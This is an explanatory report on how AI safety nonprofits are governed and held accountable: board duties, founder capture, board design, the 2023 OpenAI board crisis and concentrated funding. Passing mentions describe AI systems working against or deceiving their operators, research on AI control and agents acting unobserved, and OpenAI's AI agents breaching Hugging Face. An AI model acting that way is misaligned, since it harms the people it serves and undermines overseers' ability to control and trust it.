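# Accountability and transparency standards for AI safety research nonprofits

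## What AI safety nonprofits do and to whom they answer

An AI safety nonprofit is a charity or similar non-profit body whose main work is research, testing, training or policy aimed at reducing risks from advanced AI. Those risks include people using AI models to build weapons or break into computer systems, and developers losing control of their AI systems. Most of these nonprofits are young and small, and most rely on donations. Some test models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable systems. Others advise the governments that may regulate those companies.

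An organization is accountable to people who can find out what it does, demand reasons for it, and penalize it if those reasons are inadequate. Businesses are accountable to customers and shareholders, and governments to voters. An AI safety nonprofit has no voters or shareholders and few customers, so other people would have to hold it accountable.

The AI safety field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count posted on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site widely read in the field), estimated about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Nonprofits employ only some of them, because the count includes safety teams at AI companies, university groups and state bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Commenters thought the total was too low for the whole field, since many academics do safety research without using the label. The size of each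 organization matters more for accountability than the total. Of the 70 technical groups on the list, 55 have ten staff or fewer, and in a group that small one founder can easily hire everyone, raise the money and pick the board.

### The main kinds of organization

Technical research groups look for ways to make AI systems safer. Redwood Research, for instance, works on "AI control", methods for using an AI system safely even if it is working against its operators. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder. When OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate. A research group can thus end up judging a company's conduct, which is usually the work of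 a different kind of organization.

A third-party evaluator is an organization outside an AI company that tests the company's models or reviews its safety practices. METR, a prominent evaluator, measures what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. More recently, it has studied whether agents might act in ways that no human intended and whether anyone would notice. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free access to their models.

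Training and field-building organizations prepare people to work in the field. MATS (2026), which calls itself an "educational research nonprofit", offers a 12-week fellowship with a stipend of $6,400 a month and a computing budget. Its mentors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood. Some fellows stay on for another six to twelve months with funding, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

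Policy organizations study what governments should do. The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, had about 40 staff in the 2025 count and runs training programmes. Its alumni that year went to places including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. Advocacy groups press for particular outcomes. PauseAI campaigns and organizes protests for a halt to AI development, while Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded by a former congressman, lobbies in Washington. *AI safety ecosystem research notes*, one contractor's personal observations from a mapping project in spring 2026, put the latter group at 34 employees and probably more than $20 million a year. The contractor had not heard of the group before starting the project, which suggests that the technical and political halves of the field see little of each other.

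The last type is the regranting fund, which collects money from donors and passes it on to projects that its staff or advisers select. Longview Philanthropy runs pooled funds, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants to donors; METR lists both among its supporters. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative has a more clerical role, helping Coefficient Giving administer grants and managing expenses for 26 research groups. Regranting saves donors the work of choosing projects, but it adds another layer between them and the people who spend their money.

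### Why ordinary feedback is weak

The standard account of why nonprofits exist starts from the difficulty of checking what they do. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann set it out in 1980 under the name "contract failure". *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of someone who pays for famine relief in a distant country and cannot easily see whether the food arrived. A contract gives that person little protection, and a for-profit supplier could deliver less and keep the difference. Nonprofits may pay reasonable salaries, but a "nondistribution constraint" bars them from handing a surplus to owners. Hansmann argues that donors prefer the nonprofit form because nobody inside it profits in this way from shortchanging them.

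Later writers have narrowed contract failure theory. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, argues that the theory explains nonprofits that serve donors but confuses the analysis of those that serve customers. A post on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) proposes a separate explanation for nonprofits that earn most of their revenue from operations, as many hospitals and universities do. Neither revision does much to exempt AI safety nonprofits from the theory. METR, for example, relies on donations apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, so the donor's version of the problem applies to it.

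*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), published in the American Business Law Journal in spring 2026, raises a more damaging objection. It argues that comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers gain from cheating is a mistake, because each manager weighs only their own options and wants more income, more leisure or both. Low-quality work takes less effort and costs less, so both kinds of manager have a reason to supply it, and the nonprofit label is not a reliable signal of quality. The article is mainly about consumers buying services. Its reasoning about market prices does not carry over neatly to grants, but its point about effort does. In a research organization, "leisure" can mean working on the interesting question instead of the useful one, or hiring for prestige, and the ban on distributing profit prevents neither.

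Research on risks that may never materialize is an extreme case of contract failure. A determined donor to famine relief could send an inspector to count sacks of grain. But suppose a nonprofit spends $10 million on methods to stop AI systems from deceiving their operators, and ten years later no disaster has occurred. Its methods may have worked, someone else's may have worked, or the danger may never have existed. An inspector could not tell which, and the nonprofit itself could hardly do better. A disaster would not be much use as feedback either. METR argues that the timing and form of a loss of control are hard to predict, and that events could move too fast for people to respond once the danger is clear.

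Academic review fills only part of the gap. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics, a neighbouring field focused on injustice and present harms. They found that safety work is mostly anticipatory, and they note that its newest results often come out as preprints and blog posts, without traditional peer review. The two fields also rarely argue with each other. Using a language model to score the papers, they classed 95.4% as disengaged from the tensions between the fields. Outsiders with relevant expertise therefore provide less of a check than one might expect.

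Some of the work can be checked. Other researchers can rerun a test of a model, an incident investigation either finds the cause or fails to, and a training programme can report where its fellows went. But donors hope their money will reduce risk, and whether these outputs do that is a matter of judgement.

### What the law asks of directors

Because outsiders cannot easily measure a nonprofit's results, the law focuses on the conduct of the people in charge. In the United States, these are the board's directors, who hold final authority over the organization. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Guide for Charity Board Members* describes three main duties of directors, which are much the same in other states.

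The duty of care requires directors to act in good faith and as carefully as a sensible person would in their position. They have to read board papers, attend meetings, ask questions and look into warnings of theft or mismanagement. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* (an older edition, with figures from 2017) adds that directors should vote on their own judgement and not simply follow colleagues or management.

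The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the organization's interests ahead of their own, but it allows some deals between a charity and its directors. For example, California lets a director rent the charity an office below the market price if the board knows all the material facts, finds the deal fair and the best reasonably available, and approves it by a majority of the directors in office, not counting the interested one. California also requires at least 51 percent of a charity's directors to be "disinterested". This excludes only people whom the charity pays for anything other than serving as a director, and their family members, so the founder's closest friend or an employee of the charity's largest funder can count as disinterested.

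The duty of obedience requires directors to follow the law, the organization's governing documents and its stated purpose. A broadly worded purpose constrains them less. "Reducing risk from AI," for example, would cover both laboratory research and lobbying. METR's mission of discovering and publishing evidence about AI systems is more specific, which gives critics a clearer standard for judging the board.

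A nonprofit's board can meet its duties of care, loyalty and obedience and still spend money on research that helps nobody. Courts and attorneys general look for carelessness, self-dealing and departures from the organization's purpose, but they do not evaluate the quality of the research.

### Charity forms and fiscal sponsors

In the United States, the founders of a charity usually form a nonprofit corporation under state law, which then applies to the Internal Revenue Service for recognition under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Qualifying purposes include education and science. Recognition exempts the organization from income tax on its charitable work and generally lets donors deduct their gifts. In return, the organization must not serve private interests or support candidates for office, may lobby only to a limited extent, and in most cases must file a public annual return, the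 Form 990. Groups that mainly want to lobby often choose section 501(c)(4) instead, which allows far more lobbying but gives donors no charitable deduction.

In California's nonprofit law, a "public benefit corporation" is a charity, but in Delaware and several other states it is a for-profit company with a social purpose. The difference matters when an organization moves from one form to the other, because California law dedicates a charity's assets irrevocably to charitable purposes. A board that closes the charity must pass them to a nonprofit with the same or similar aims. A charity may still sell what it owns. Ought, a 501(c)(3) that did AI alignment research, sold its intellectual property in 2023 to Elicit, a new for-profit public benefit corporation, and most of its staff moved there. *AI safety ecosystem research notes* compares this to the restructuring of OpenAI and raises the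 question of how Ought's donors feel. A friend of Elicit's founders replied that Ought had spent about $10 million in its lifetime, had received about $8 million for its Elicit shares, and could now spend that on its mission. If those estimates are right, the rule kept the proceeds in charitable use, though it left the board to judge whether the price was fair.

In the United Kingdom, an organization is a charity if its purposes are exclusively charitable and serve the public benefit. It can be a company limited by guarantee, a charitable incorporated organisation, a trust or an unincorporated association. Its trustees are the people with final authority, whatever the organization calls them, and their duties are broadly similar to those of American directors. The Charity Commission registers and supervises charities in England and Wales, while Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own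 regulators.

A new project can put off becoming a charity by finding a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that legally houses it. The sponsor receives donations meant for the project, keeps them in a restricted account and usually charges a fee. According to the California Department of Justice, the sponsor also retains discretion and control over the money and reports it on its own Form 990. The sponsor's directors carry the legal duties, and a project's advisory board has only the influence that the sponsor and the project leader choose to give it. Because the project files no Form 990 of its own, outsiders may be unable to separate its spending from the sponsor's totals.

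### Members and communities

Some charities have legal members, who have powers that customers and donors lack. In California, members with voting rights can elect and remove directors, vote on mergers and bylaw changes, inspect certain records, and sue directors on the corporation's behalf. The board cannot abolish their membership without their consent. But members generally have no right to attend board meetings.

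California does not require a charity to have any members, and the "honorary members" whom many charities recognize for gifts or service have no vote. Under British law, a charitable incorporated organisation can similarly have a wider voting membership or have its trustees as its only members. In a charity with no voting members, the board commonly elects its own successors.

People in AI safety often speak of a "community" of researchers, former fellows, donors, forum readers and staff of allied organizations. Its members may feel that an organization belongs to them in some sense, and they may be the organization's best-informed critics. They have no vote unless the bylaws grant one, but they can argue in public, which sometimes works. When a researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence objected that only perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 staff belonged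 in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, its author conceded the point and offered to lower the figure. A board can ignore its community's objections, as the author could have ignored this one.

### Who can reward or punish

Six groups have some hold over a typical AI safety nonprofit.

| Group | What it can see and do |
| --- | --- |
| Board | Directors can inspect the records and dismiss the chief executive, though in practice they see mostly what management shows them. |
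| Funders | Large funders read proposals, budgets and progress reports, and can renew a grant, end it or attach conditions. |
| Staff | Employees see the daily work and can object, resign or speak out, at some risk to their careers. |
| AI companies that grant access | They see how evaluators use their models, may see findings before publication, and can widen or withdraw access. |
| Regulators | Tax authorities, charity regulators and attorneys general see filings and complaints, and can demand records, impose penalties or go to court. |
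| Press | Reporters see public documents and whatever sources tell them, and can expose a problem but cannot order anyone to fix it. |

The table leaves out the people the work is supposed to protect, because they neither pay for the work nor receive reports on it. The groups it lists have their own interests. An AI company has the technical knowledge to spot a poor evaluation but also a reason to prefer a flattering one. Funders could be the strongest check, but a handful of them supply much of the field's money, so a single funder's mistake can go uncorrected.

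The press depends least on the organizations' goodwill, and its reporting can get results. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the United Nations conceded conflicts of interest after Byline Times traced links between its AI panel and funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. But that was a UN body, with a public profile that a ten-person research group lacks. Some of the money for AI journalism also now comes from close to the field. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley nonprofit with ties to the AI safety movement was paying for coverage of artificial intelligence.

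## Building a board that can overrule the founder

A nonprofit's board can vote to dismiss the chief executive, which funders and reporters cannot do. In a young organization, though, the chief executive is often the founder, who also picked the directors. Founder capture occurs when the founder in practice controls the board that should be overseeing them. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and it can begin on the day the founder registers the charity.

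### How founder capture arises

A new charity needs directors before it has the money or reputation to attract strangers, so the founder asks friends and colleagues. *Strong Boards an Antidote to Founder Syndrome*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, traces later problems to this way of recruiting and adds that far too many boards have only a cursory understanding of their role. A friend who joined as a favour is likely to see the job as supporting the founder rather than supervising them. When a director leaves, the others tend to pick a replacement from the same circle.

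The founder also controls most of what directors learn. The board of a small research group might meet four times a year and read papers that the founder wrote, so it hears about a failed project only if the founder mentions it. The Philanthropist's *Avoiding founder’s syndrome through good governance* (2025) advises directors to look beyond what the founder tells them, especially if they suspect they are not being told everything. But directors need some information before they can become suspicious.

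Many funders back a researcher whose judgement they trust, and that researcher handles the relationship from then on. "Founder's syndrome" is the usual name for a founder keeping too much control, and Texas Commission on the Arts' *Challenge of Founder's Syndrome* lists among its symptoms a founder who alone knows where every penny of every grant went. Directors who think about replacing such a founder have to worry about whether the grants would continue, even if the founder makes no threat. Directors also defer to founders, which The Philanthropist compares to people seeing a parent apparently mistreat a child and hesitating to step in because they presume the parent knows best.

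There is little evidence on how often this happens. Block and Rosenberg's *Toward an Understanding of Founder's Syndrome* (2002) surveyed Colorado nonprofits to study founders' power and privilege, comparing founder-led organizations with the rest. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Rediagnosing Founder's Syndrome* (2013) reports that, in that survey, 31% of founder-led organizations had term limits for directors, compared with 49% of the others, and 80% had boards that met at least quarterly, compared with 87%. About three-quarters of respondents in both groups named either the executive director or the board chair as the most influential person in board meetings, but those in founder-led organizations named the executive director more often.

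Block and Rosenberg concluded that some of the stories about founder's syndrome held considerable truth. Nonprofit Quarterly calls the results inconclusive because founder-led organizations did better on other measures: they were more likely to have reviewed their mission in the past year, to get full participation at board meetings and to send out the agenda in advance. A board controlled by the founder could do all of those things, since good attendance and early agendas don't weaken the founder's control. Founder-led organizations were also less likely to have term limits, but this is weak evidence too, because they had smaller budgets and small organizations may have fewer written rules.

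Boards can also fail to supervise leaders who are not founders. *When Founder's Syndrome Is Used for Personal Gain* (2021) describes a charismatic executive director who had not founded his nonprofit, but whose board saw no need to check his power because he had made the organization grow. A board should therefore worry about any chief executive it has stopped questioning.

### Counting votes on a five-seat board

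Suppose an AI safety nonprofit has five directors. The founder is its paid chief executive, and the co-founder is its paid research director. The third director is a programme officer at the foundation that supplies most of the nonprofit's budget. The fourth is an old friend of the founder. The fifth, perhaps a retired hospital administrator, knew none of the others before joining.

US charities must report their number of "independent" voting directors on the Form 990, and the IRS's *Form 990 Part VI* guidance bars them from using a definition of their own. Under the IRS instructions, a director is independent only if all of these conditions held throughout the tax year:

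- Neither the charity nor a related organization paid the director as an officer or employee, and nobody else gave the director reportable pay for services to them.
- The director received no more than $10,000 from them as a contractor, leaving aside reasonable pay for board service.
- Neither the director nor a family member was involved in a transaction that the charity must report on Schedule L of the form. According to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, these include loans, grants and business deals with insiders, subject to various thresholds.
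- Neither the director nor a family member was involved in a transaction of that kind with a related organization.

Under one test, a director can give the charity any amount of money and still count as independent, and friendships are not considered. A stricter test, which gives very different results, counts directors as independent only if they have no job, contract or close personal tie that would make it hard to oppose management.

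| Director | Independent on the Form 990? | Independent under the stricter test? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founder | No: draws a salary | No |
| Co-founder | No: draws a salary | No: also works for the founder |
| Programme officer | Yes | No: probably recommended the grant and would have to explain its failure |
| Friend | Yes | No: could lose the friendship |
| Outsider | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **3 of 5** | **1 of 5** |

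The programme officer is the hardest to classify. The foundation pays the officer for its own work, not for services to the charity, so the officer passes the Form 990 independence test, though the answer would be less clear if the foundation treated the board seat as part of the officer's paid duties. The officer does not depend on the founder for income and may be the only board member the founder fears. But dismissing the founder could mean admitting that the foundation backed the wrong person.

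If the bylaws require a majority of the directors in office, dismissing the founder takes three of the five votes. The founder and co-founder will presumably vote no, so the programme officer, the friend and the outsider must all vote yes. The Form 990 would show an independent majority, yet the founder's friend could block the dismissal alone. Keeping the founder out of the vote doesn't help, because the motion still needs three of the remaining four votes. If the bylaws require two-thirds, or four votes, the founder needs only one ally to block the dismissal.

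If a second outsider replaced the friend, the two outsiders and the programme officer could dismiss the founder. If a third outsider also replaced the co-founder, the three outsiders could dismiss the founder without the programme officer, who represents the funder. The number of independent directors reported on Form 990 would stay at three after the first change and rise to four after the second, so the count would not show the change that ends the friend's veto.

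### What research on boards has found

*Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (Ostrower, 2007) reports the largest survey. In 2005 the Urban Institute mailed questionnaires to the chief executives of a random sample of US charities, chosen to include enough large ones, and received 5,115 replies (41%). Only 52% of respondents described their boards as very active in financial oversight, 32% in monitoring programmes, and 17% in monitoring the board's own performance. The survey also found that 26% of boards did not assess at least every two years whether the organization was achieving its mission. Chief executives were describing their own boards, so the true figures may be worse.

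Ostrower then compared how active boards were, holding other features such as size and field constant. Boards were less active in every role except fundraising when organizations put more weight on friendship with current directors in recruiting. They were more active in every role except influencing public policy when organizations looked for people willing to give time.

Nonprofit finance expert Dan Prives objected that the sample included too many small organizations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Board Study Slanted Too Much Toward Smaller Charities* (2007) reported that nearly 85% of the respondents spent less than $2 million a year. That is a reason for caution in applying the findings to hospitals and universities, but less of a concern for research groups with ten staff. Ostrower later published a separate report on the nearly 1,900 charities in the sample that spent between $500,000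 and $5 million. She urged their boards to set membership criteria carefully and monitor their own performance better, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Midsize Charities Urged to Set New Board Policies* (2008).

*Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, 2015) examines theft and other unauthorized use of charities' assets, which US charities must disclose on the Form 990 when the sums are significant. The researchers took 764 reports of such diversions from 2008 to 2012 and matched each with a charity of similar size, in the same field and year, that had reported none. They tested eleven safeguards together. Charities with an outside audit, a board that received the Form 990 before filing, or a conflict of interest policy were less likely to report a diversion. Charities with government grants, restricted donations or public debt, and those that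 kept management in-house, were also less likely to report one.

The article reports a reduction of about 35% for an audit and 38% for government grants, but these appear to be the regression coefficients read directly as percentages. The usual conversion for a logistic model gives odds about 30% lower for each.

Board independence was less clearly linked to fewer diversions. On average, 81% of directors were independent at charities that reported a diversion, compared with 84% at the others. When Harris and colleagues tested independence without the other safeguards, a higher share of independent directors was associated with fewer diversions. When they included all eleven safeguards in the model, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance (p = 0.308). This may be partly because they used the Form 990 definition of independence, under which the founder's friend in the five-seat example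 is as independent as the retired hospital administrator.

These correlations cannot show that changing a board would change what happens. A founder's character may explain why they welcome scrutiny, recruit strangers, pay for an audit and are less likely to steal. Government agencies may choose charities that are already well run. A careless board may also never notice a theft, which Harris and colleagues point out would make good governance look less useful than it is. They claim only an association. Neither study examined whether the board could remove its founder or measured the quality of anyone's research. Preventing theft is much easier for a board than noticing that a research programme has stopped being useful.

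### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss their chief executive, but he was reinstated five days later. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and at the time, before its 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit business that made ChatGPT. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) explain in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that the board chose its own successors and shareholders could not vote directors out. This structure was meant to let directors put safety ahead of profit.

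OpenAI's board had six members. Sam Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work for OpenAI. They were one vote short of a majority, so they needed an insider's vote to dismiss Altman.

At the spring 2026 hearing of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. McCauley testified to concerns that Altman was not forthcoming enough for the company's unusual structure to work. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she also discussed an episode in which Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner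 removed.

Better information came from Altman's colleagues. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote. By some accounts, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, gave him screenshots and records of text messages, and he took a 52-page memo to the board. The Verge Today (2026) reports that Sutskever and the three outside directors signed the decision on 16 November.

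*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reconstructs what followed. On 17 November OpenAI announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned the same day. By 18 November, under pressure from staff and investors, the board reportedly wanted both men back. On 19 November it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. The next day Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. On 22 November Altman returned as chief executive under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. He had no board seat at first but later regained one.

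The staff had no vote, but they could leave, and their letter said Microsoft had assured them of jobs. The directors had no comparable support. They had told almost nobody in advance, which kept Altman from organizing against them but also meant they couldn't find out whether the staff would accept the decision. Their public explanation gave employees little reason to side with them. Even Murati, whose evidence had helped bring about the dismissal, is the first signatory listed on the letter demanding that the directors resign. While Altman was out, he texted her to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026).

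The trial did not settle whether the directors had been right. McCauley, Toner and Murati all criticized Altman's conduct in recorded testimony; Murati said he told different people opposite things, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. But the case was about Musk's claims that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, which the judge dismissed after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

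Even without a company like Microsoft offering to hire its staff, a ten-person research group can lose them within a week if a funder pays for the founder's next organization. Before voting to dismiss a founder, a board should find out as much as it can about whether its main funder would keep supporting the organization, who would run it the next day, and what the board can tell the staff.

### Designing the board

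Three directors is the usual minimum for a nonprofit board, and the Better Business Bureau's Wise Giving Alliance, which sets standards for charities, asks for five, according to Kahn Litwin's *Governing Body, Policies and Disclosure Sections of the Form 990*. A three-person board is quick to assemble, but if the founder holds one seat, the other two directors must agree to overrule the founder. A board is too small if one absence stops it from acting. A large board brings in more skills and contacts, but its directors may each feel that someone else is responsible. Ostrower found no sign that larger boards were less active, but a board is too large if a few members settle everything before the meeting. For a small AI safety nonprofit, five to seven seats is a reasonable range, because the board can still function after losing one director to illness and another to a conflict of interest.

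**Appointment and removal.** Letting the board choose its own successors protects the mission from outsiders with other aims, but it also keeps control with the founder's original group. Giving members, staff or another organization the right to appoint some directors ends that group's exclusive control over appointments. In Ostrower's survey, boards with at least one director elected by members were more active in several roles, including financial oversight and monitoring programmes. Sharing appointments can also let a faction, or a funder with a seat, pursue its own interests. The power to remove directors matters as much as the power to appoint them. If the bylaws make the founder the only voting member, the founder may be able to replace the whole board, and a board candidate should check for this before accepting.

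**Term limits.** Directors who serve for decades know the organization well but rarely rethink their first loyalties. The Society for Nonprofit Organizations describes a charity without rotating terms where, 15 years after the founder's death, the directors he had installed to rubber-stamp his decisions were still following his outdated practices. At another organization, several new directors who had little or no history with the founder were willing to argue for a new direction. The founder lost the argument and chose not to serve another term. Ostrower found that boards with term limits were more active in evaluating the chief executive but no different in most other roles. Because so many roles were tested, one such result could be chance.

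Term limits can also backfire. If directors leave after six years and the founder never does, the founder always knows more than they do. The founder's board seat should therefore come up for renewal too, and terms should end in different years so that experienced directors overlap with new ones.

The chair sets the agenda, runs the meeting and is the person a worried employee or director would normally call. A founder who chairs the board can keep a subject off the agenda indefinitely. Some founders take the chair because nobody else has time, which may be true in the first year but is a poor reason to continue. A chair from outside management is safer, but is of little use if the founder still drafts the agenda and the minutes. The founder can attend and speak at meetings without having a vote. Among charities with a paid chief executive, 21% gave that person a vote, and Ostrower found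 that boards with a voting chief executive were less active in financial oversight and policy-setting.

**Meetings without the chief executive.** A board can set aside part of every meeting for directors to talk without the founder or other staff. Founders sometimes take this as an insult, and a small board may find it awkward, so it should happen at every meeting, whether or not anything is wrong. If the first such session takes place during a crisis, calling it alerts the founder. Directors also need information that doesn't come through the founder, from a yearly conversation with the auditor and a few with staff whom the founder did not select. At OpenAI, senior colleagues' concerns strengthened those of the outside directors, but only at a late stage.

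**Decisions reserved to the board.** A written list can specify which decisions need a board vote. It would normally cover the budget, the founder's pay, deals with directors or their companies, new legal entities and changes to the mission. An AI safety nonprofit might add contracts with AI companies and any grant large enough to make it dependent on one donor. An overly long list slows the work and draws directors into management, but if the list is too short, the board hears about big decisions afterwards and ends up approving what it can no longer control. The rules can also require that directors be told beforehand about events that need no vote, such as a major publication. Rules alone may not be enough, because a dominant founder can sometimes bypass them, as Harris and colleagues note.

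In a yearly review, the board should compare the chief executive's work with goals it agreed in advance, hear from staff in confidence and set the executive's pay. Among charities with a paid chief executive, 54% told Ostrower that their boards were very active in this. Founders may fairly object that research does not follow annual goals, but a board can still ask which projects the founder stopped and why, who left and what they said. A review has failed if it consists only of praise and a pay rise, or if the founder picks who gives feedback.

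A review can also lead to remedies short of dismissing the founder. Nonprofit Quarterly cites Greg Mortenson, founder of the Central Asia Institute, who had to repay the charity $1 million after allegations of financial irregularity. The magazine argues that he was a poor manager, not a criminal, and that the board should have found people to make up for his weaknesses before the scandal broke.

**Succession.** The board needs an emergency plan that names who would take over immediately, and a separate plan for an orderly departure. Bridgespan Group's *Making Founder Successions Work* (2018) reports that keeping the founder in some role often gave the best results, contrary to the usual advice that founders make a clean break so that their successors can lead without interference. Bridgespan found 106 founder transitions in a random sample of 2,000 organizations and surveyed leaders and directors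 at 202 organizations that had been through one. However, founders who leave on good terms are probably more likely to be given such a role, which could account for part of the result.

The NonProfit Times' *Time To Let Go* describes a planned handover at Hope Worldwide that began in February 2007. That July, the board approved Randy Jordan, the chief operating officer, to take over the following May. The founders left the payroll but stayed as volunteers, and Jordan credited the board chair's active role. A board has waited too long to plan succession if only the founder knows the main funders or can sign for the bank account.

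### Insiders, outsiders and open recruitment

People who favour insiders argue first that directors need expertise. A director with no technical background may be unable to tell a serious research programme from one that only sounds impressive. Directors who know the field can also decide quickly and are less likely to pull the organization towards safer, more conventional work. In a related argument for founders, Nonprofit Quarterly suggests that many lose their influence too early, before others have absorbed their vision. It cites Steve Jobs, whom Apple fired in 1985 and who later returned to rebuild the company. Ostrower's results give the expertise argument some support, since boards that recruited for knowledge of the mission area were more active in several roles.

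A board can get technical expertise without appointing the founder's friends or employees. The founder can explain the research without having a vote, and the board can hire a reviewer for technical questions. Finding independent directors is harder, because the field is so small that nearly everyone who understands the work knows the founder, has worked with the founder or might want a job from the founder. Shared commitment to the mission does not solve this, since directors who agree that AI is dangerous may be even more reluctant to harm an organization they think is helping.

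Advertising board seats openly reaches people whom nobody on the board knows. Rethink Priorities, One for the World and Effective Ventures, all part of the effective altruism movement, have tried it. One for the World found more than 20 applicants it considered suitable, including some it would never have approached because it assumed they would refuse. Advertising may also ease a general shortage of directors. In Ostrower's survey, 70% of charities had difficulty finding directors, and those with more difficulty had less active boards.

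Critics reply that outside directors may provide little real oversight. A founder with something to hide can recruit prominent people they don't know who are too busy to read the accounts, and an outsider who relies on the founder for all their information is easy to mislead. Someone new to AI safety might also push for changes without understanding their drawbacks. These are good reasons to select directors carefully and train new ones, but well-connected insiders can be just as busy and just as trusting.

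A mixed board makes sense for most AI safety nonprofits. At least two directors should understand the research, and at least one should be able to read financial accounts and know how to supervise a chief executive. Directors who pass the stricter test of independence should hold enough votes to dismiss the founder on their own, which means three seats on a five-seat board. If the founder cannot find enough such people by asking around, they should advertise.

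## Taking money without losing independence

A board with a majority of independent directors can dismiss the founder, but it will still hesitate to upset a donor who pays for most of the budget. For many AI safety nonprofits, that donor is Coefficient Giving.

### How concentrated the funding is

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Longview Philanthropy, one of the better-known alternatives, directed just over $50 million in 2025, some of it to causes other than AI.

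Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient staff expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026 and more from dozens of other funders.

In October 2026, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of technology culture, published a map of the field's money that attributes about 71% of some $2.9 billion, or roughly $2.1 billion, to Coefficient. The total includes projections as well as past grants, so it is not a record of money spent. Weiss-Blatt is also a critic of the field who has long argued that a small circle of rich donors is behind it. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier count of hers, which came to more than $1 billion and also put Coefficient, Moskovitz's organization, far ahead of the rest. Coefficient is clearly the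 largest funder, though its exact share is open to dispute. Its own figures for 2024 to 2026 add up to about $1.5 billion, and Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) appealed for other donors to join it.

Counting funds makes the field's funding look more diverse than it is. Lightcone Commons, a fund that opened in 2026, got its initial money from Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund and others, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. Such funds add new people who choose grants, which has some value, but a nonprofit with three funders may still depend on one or two fortunes. Before treating its funders as separate, a nonprofit should ask each one where the funder's money comes from.

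### How a funder steers without giving orders

Most grants last one to a few years, so a grantee is always approaching its next renewal. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, received a three-year, $68 million renewal from Coefficient, more than double what Coefficient had given it over the previous four years. Epoch is using the money to roughly triple its capacity. When the grant ends, Epoch will need another of similar size or have to lay off recent hires. Coefficient encourages this kind of growth and asks grantees to consider larger computing budgets and higher salaries. There may be good research reasons for that, but each expansion makes it harder for other funders to support the grantee if Coefficient stops.

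Restricted grants, which the grantee may spend only on a stated purpose, can reduce its independence gradually. Suppose a group wants to study both model testing and company governance, but its main funder pays only for testing. The group is still free to work on governance, but it hires testers, who propose more tests, and after a few years the governance programme has one staff member and no budget.

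Self-censorship is harder to detect, because nobody can count the criticisms that people decided not to publish. A researcher who thinks the main funder's favourite research agenda is a dead end has a reason to write about something else. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization because it serves Anthropic's interests. The accusation is hard to test, since a funder that simply thought the campaign ineffective would have made the same decision. Still, other groups can see who gets money and who doesn't, and draw their own conclusions about why.

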